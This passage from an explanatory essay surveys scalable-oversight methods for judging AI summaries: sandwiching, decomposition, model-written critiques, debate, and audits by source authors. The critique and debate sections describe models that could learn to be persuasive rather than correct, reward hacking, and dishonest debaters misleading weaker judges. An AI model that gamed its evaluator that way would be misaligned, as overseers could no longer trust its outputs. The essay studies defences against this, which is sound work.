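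Some evidence supports this hope. Stiennon and colleagues' labelers rated the RLHF summaries as more accurate than those of models trained only to imitate the posters, so rewarding overall preference did not reduce accuracy as outsiders judged it. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), people and several LLM judges checked 100 short factual answers from before reinforcement learning and 100 from after. Most of the LLM judges agreed with people more often after the training, and none accepted an answer that people had rejected. But short factual answers leave a model little room to be persuasive.

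Better judging can help too. The judge in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* accepted only about 1% of wrong answers when it had to commit to its own answer first. Committing first works for a math problem with one answer, but a story can have many good summaries.

A more capable model also needs a more capable judge. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared responses that models had revised with and without a user's feedback, in cases where the feedback should have led to a better revision. When the feedback concerned problems that a small model, Qwen3-8B, had failed to fix by itself, the much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the better version 81% of the time. For problems that Gemini 3 Flash had failed to fix, that figure was only 55%, barely better than guessing. Like a source author, a user can point out faults that neither the model nor its judge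 recognizes.

None of these 2026 experiments involved summaries. The invented example would be easy to test on real summaries. Authors could mark the errors in summaries from the same model before and after training, and researchers could compare the number of errors of each kind.

Other researchers are trying to change training so that a judge's weaknesses matter less. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that debate kept a model's accuracy near its peak when it would otherwise have declined. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes describing the real evaluator to the model during training, then describing an ideal evaluator when people use the model. The model might then drop habits that only a weak evaluator would reward, if it can recognize the errors the real evaluator missed.

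## Ways to judge a summary without the author's knowledge

A judge who misses errors may lack time, skill or information. Researchers have tried several ways to compensate, so that people who haven't read a text can still judge claims about it. Most of the experiments date from 2021 to 2024 and used models that are now very old, so they are better evidence about how the methods work than about how well current models would do.

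### Sandwiching, with authors as the experts

Researchers can test such methods with sandwiching, a design Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Non-experts work with a model, and experts grade the result only at the end. Bowman and colleagues explain that the non-experts may not use anything the experts have written, and that the researchers change the method and try again if the result falls short. The goal is a method that works on the first attempt, because one day there may be no expert to correct the mistakes.

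Bowman and colleagues tested the simplest method, chatting with the model. Participants had five minutes to answer multiple-choice questions about a story too long to read in that time. They got 49% right alone and 77% with the model, while the model alone got at most 67%. Combining four participants' answers, weighted by confidence, raised the score to 86%, while people with unlimited time got about 94%. These results come from only four people, who also saw the correct answer after each question.

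The participants' best strategy was to ask the model for a quotation and check it against the story. They found the model less helpful on questions of interpretation, such as the story's message, because it invented things more often.

No experts took part, because the questions already had answers. For summaries, the original authors could be the experts. A writer would supply an unpublished story, and non-experts would use a model to write the most faithful summary they could in a limited time. The writer would then mark the errors and cite the passage that revealed each one, or note that no passage did. Only errors that a passage revealed would count against the method, because nobody could have caught the others from the text.

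### Judging a book in pieces

Wu and colleagues summarized books in stages using decomposition, which divides a large task into parts that people can judge quickly. They split each book into about 200 passages of roughly 450 words. The model summarized each passage, then combined the summaries in groups, at first 10 to 13 at a time. Labelers compared each summary only with the text the model had just summarized. For the original passages, this took about two and a half minutes of reading and a minute and a half per comparison.

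Two labelers read each of 40 popular books from 2020 in full and rated the finished summaries from 1 to 7 for overall quality. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and just over 15% scored 5. On average, the model's summaries were much worse than those the labelers had written themselves. They also scored lower than the summaries at any single stage, because mistakes carried over from one stage to the next.

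One mistake came from *Pride and Prejudice*. A man asks for the main character's hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that he means for a dance. The model, working from a short passage, wrote that he had asked for "her hand in marriage". A labeler at the next stage would see only that claim and would have to accept a summary that reported a proposal.

Some meaning disappears even if every labeler does the job perfectly. Wu and colleagues worry about small details that suggest growing love or resentment, each too minor to include in a chapter summary. The same could happen on a smaller scale in the story about August if her glimpses of the creature fell in one passage and the neighbor's question about a large dog in another. A summary of the second passage could reasonably leave out the question, and then no labeler at a later stage could connect the two.

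Wu and colleagues suggest letting labelers consult the book when the summaries confuse them. That would help with contradictions, but a labeler has no reason to look up something that seems clear. Today's models can process a whole book at once, but a person checking the summary still has limited time to read.

### Showing the judge possible flaws

Confirming a flaw is usually easier than finding one. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) therefore trained a model to write short critiques, each identifying a flaw in a summary. In one example, a story describes a quiet king who does all the work himself, and its last words reveal that he is Steve from the video game Minecraft. The summary sets the story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique points out that the setting is a video game.

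Labelers looked for flaws in summaries, either without help or with eight of the model's critiques. With the critiques, they found about 50% more flaws and criticized 78% of the model-written summaries, compared with 54% without them. Most of the additional flaws were minor, and more were omissions than inaccuracies.

Finding more flaws is only useful if the flaws are real, so the researchers had people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-detect flaw and then judge the flaws that other labelers reported.

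| Result for the deliberately misleading summaries | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Labelers found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Reported flaws that the summary's writer considered valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid flaws reported per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

Labelers reported more flaws in total, but the share that were valid hardly changed, so invalid complaints must also have risen, from about 0.2 to 0.4 per summary. Even with help, labelers missed more than half of the planted flaws.

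A bigger danger is a false critique that sounds right, like the GPT-4 suggestions that misled workers in STORYSUMM. Saunders and colleagues trained their model to imitate human critiques, but a model rewarded whenever a labeler accepts its critique could learn to be persuasive instead of correct. Saunders and colleagues also told their labelers to read only as much of the text as they needed, so the labelers might not find the passage that proved a critique wrong.

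A lack of critiques doesn't prove that a summary is faithful. Saunders and colleagues found that their models could recognize poor summaries better than they could explain what was wrong with them.

### Debates about a story the judge can't read

In a debate, a second model can challenge a misleading claim. Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 that two equally capable models argue for opposite answers while a less capable judge decides between them. They hoped lying would be harder than exposing a lie.

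*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested debate with people. The debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team, read science fiction stories and argued about multiple-choice questions. The judges saw only short quotations from the stories. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models as the debaters. Both studies compared debate with "consultancy", in which the judge questions a single adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time.

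| Study | Debaters | Judges | Correct with no help | Correct with consultancy | Correct with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | Not tested | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | Not tested | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

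Both studies relied on quotations, which software marked as genuine only if they matched the story word for word. A debater with the wrong answer could invent a plausible plot but not the evidence for it, and the opponent could quote the lines that contradicted it. A dishonest consultant has no opponent, so the judge has to work out what is missing. In human consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence in 52% of the mistaken verdicts. Judges in the human debates could do well even though they saw only about 3.5% of the story on average.

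Khan and colleagues also tried removing the quotations, with GPT-4 Turbo as both debater and judge, and accuracy fell. Accuracy was highest when the debaters could only quote and not argue, presumably because arguments gave the debater with the wrong answer more room to mislead.

Debate is still a poor substitute for reading the source. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on nine tasks, three of which involved a text hidden from the judge. On those three, debate helped all but the weakest judge, but every judge did best when it had the text. Anyone who has time to compare a summary with its source should therefore do so. On tasks without a hidden text, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone.

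Quotations can't settle a question that the text leaves open. Suppose one debater defends the summary "The trial ended in March" and the other argues that the trial only paused. Both can quote "We stopped the trial in March", and the software will mark both quotations as genuine, so the judge has no good way to choose between them.

The experiments provide little evidence about such cases because the researchers chose questions with clear answers. Both studies used only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly, and Khan and colleagues also required readers to agree that the answer was unambiguous. Michael and colleagues still attributed 4% of mistaken verdicts in debates, and 8% in consultancies, to answers that required large inferences or guesses beyond the text. They had told judges to pick the answer that the question's writer considered correct, and the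 story's author had no part in deciding which answer was correct.

### What experiments in 2025 and 2026 add

Newer experiments have tested whether debate can correct someone who starts out wrong. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes a test about little-known scientific and technological developments, run in several versions with 507 people. About half began with a false belief about the topic. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and neither side had a hidden text to quote.

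The judges' accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after they read a debate. After consultancy it went from 51% to 49%, a difference that could easily be chance. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 46% to 65%. Even the best method left about a third of the verdicts wrong. The experiment may be relevant to readers who have settled on a mistaken interpretation of a story, but nobody has shown that the result applies to them.

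Language models benefited less consistently. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be chance. Discussion among several copies of Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes made their judgments worse. In groups of seven, outnumbered judges gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. Groups of different models showed the opposite pattern, at 11% and 28%. A panel of LLM judges checking summaries should probably include different models, because otherwise one judge that notices a subtle error may give in to the others.

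Carro and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Elasky and colleagues, which found that without hidden information, debate helps only if the debaters are better than the judge at telling which answer is right. When only the author can recognize an error, neither debater has that advantage. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 comparison of four oversight games in which debate did best for a given gap in ability, but all four became less successful as the supervised system grew stronger.

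*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes two ways a check can fail. The check may let a false claim through even when done correctly, or a person may carry it out incorrectly. Errors that only the author can catch get through in the first way, which better instructions and more time don't prevent, though they do reduce the second kind of failure.

### Using a little of the author's time

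If only the author knows a fact, somebody has to ask her. She could write check questions, with answers, before anyone summarizes her text. The physician might ask, "Did the trial end for good in March?" and answer, "No, it resumed in June." A crowdworker or an LLM judge could then check any summary against these answers and fail it only if it implied something different, so a summary that didn't mention the end of the trial would pass.

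The author would write the questions once, and they would remain useful for later models as long as developers kept them out of training. She should note which answers the text supports, so that people who want to judge by the text alone can ignore the others. Wu and colleagues similarly had a model answer questions about books from its summaries, but those questions came from Wikipedia, not from the books' authors.

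Check questions are limited because the author has to predict the errors. August's creator would probably ask about the neighbor and the dog. But a novelist would hardly think to ask whether her heroine visits a sister in Lisbon when the book mentions neither the sister nor the city.

An audit of randomly chosen summaries can catch errors that nobody predicted. Suppose an inexpensive LLM judge checks 10,000 summaries of texts by different authors and passes 9,000. The developer picks 200 passed and 50 rejected summaries at random, then asks the authors to check them without revealing the judge's verdicts.

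| Judge's verdict | Share of all summaries | Checked by authors | Faithful according to authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 90% | 200 | 170 (85%) |
| Rejected | 10% | 50 | 10 (20%) |

To correct the judge's pass rate, the developer weights each group by its share of all the summaries:

0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.785

About 78.5% of the summaries are faithful, not 90%. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.90² × 0.85 × 0.15 / 200 + 0.10² × 0.20 × 0.80 / 50), or about 4.6 percentage points, so the true figure is probably between 74% and 83%. The judge caught only about 37% of the unfaithful summaries. Because it missed so many, it did little to make the estimate more precise. Asking authors about 250 summaries chosen without regard to its verdicts would have given a margin of about 5.1 points.

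The authors' reasons for objecting are useful too. Suppose they objected to 30 of the passed summaries, citing a passage for 24 and relying on unstated knowledge for the other six. Judged by the text alone, 176 of those 200 summaries are faithful, which raises the overall estimate to about 81%. The other six suggest that about 2.7% of all the summaries passed the judge with an author-only error and no other error the authors noticed. Because this estimate rests on only six cases, the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 6%.

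The audit would take 7 to 14 hours in total, or a few minutes per author, if authors worked as fast as the fiction writers, who rated three summaries in 5 to 10 minutes. But those writers missed some errors. If the authors in this example overlooked a fifth of the unfaithful summaries and made no false complaints, the true share of faithful summaries would be about 73%. The estimate would also be wrong if annoyed authors were more likely to reply than satisfied ones. The developer should follow up with people who don't answer, and have someone else check the passages that authors cite. The developer would need a new audit after further training, because the judge may catch a smaller share of the errors that remain.

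Authors could also correct summaries already online, as Nelson suggested for the ACM's library. This would help readers directly and focus effort on texts whose authors care enough to look, but a publisher would still need a random audit to estimate the error rate.

Some authors would use corrections to make their work sound more important. A publisher could ask for a supporting passage with each correction and have an editor check it. If the correction relied on something the text doesn't state, the publisher could add a note signed by the author instead of changing the summary. For example, a physician's note might read, "The trial resumed in June." Readers would learn what happened and see that the information came from the physician, not the report.
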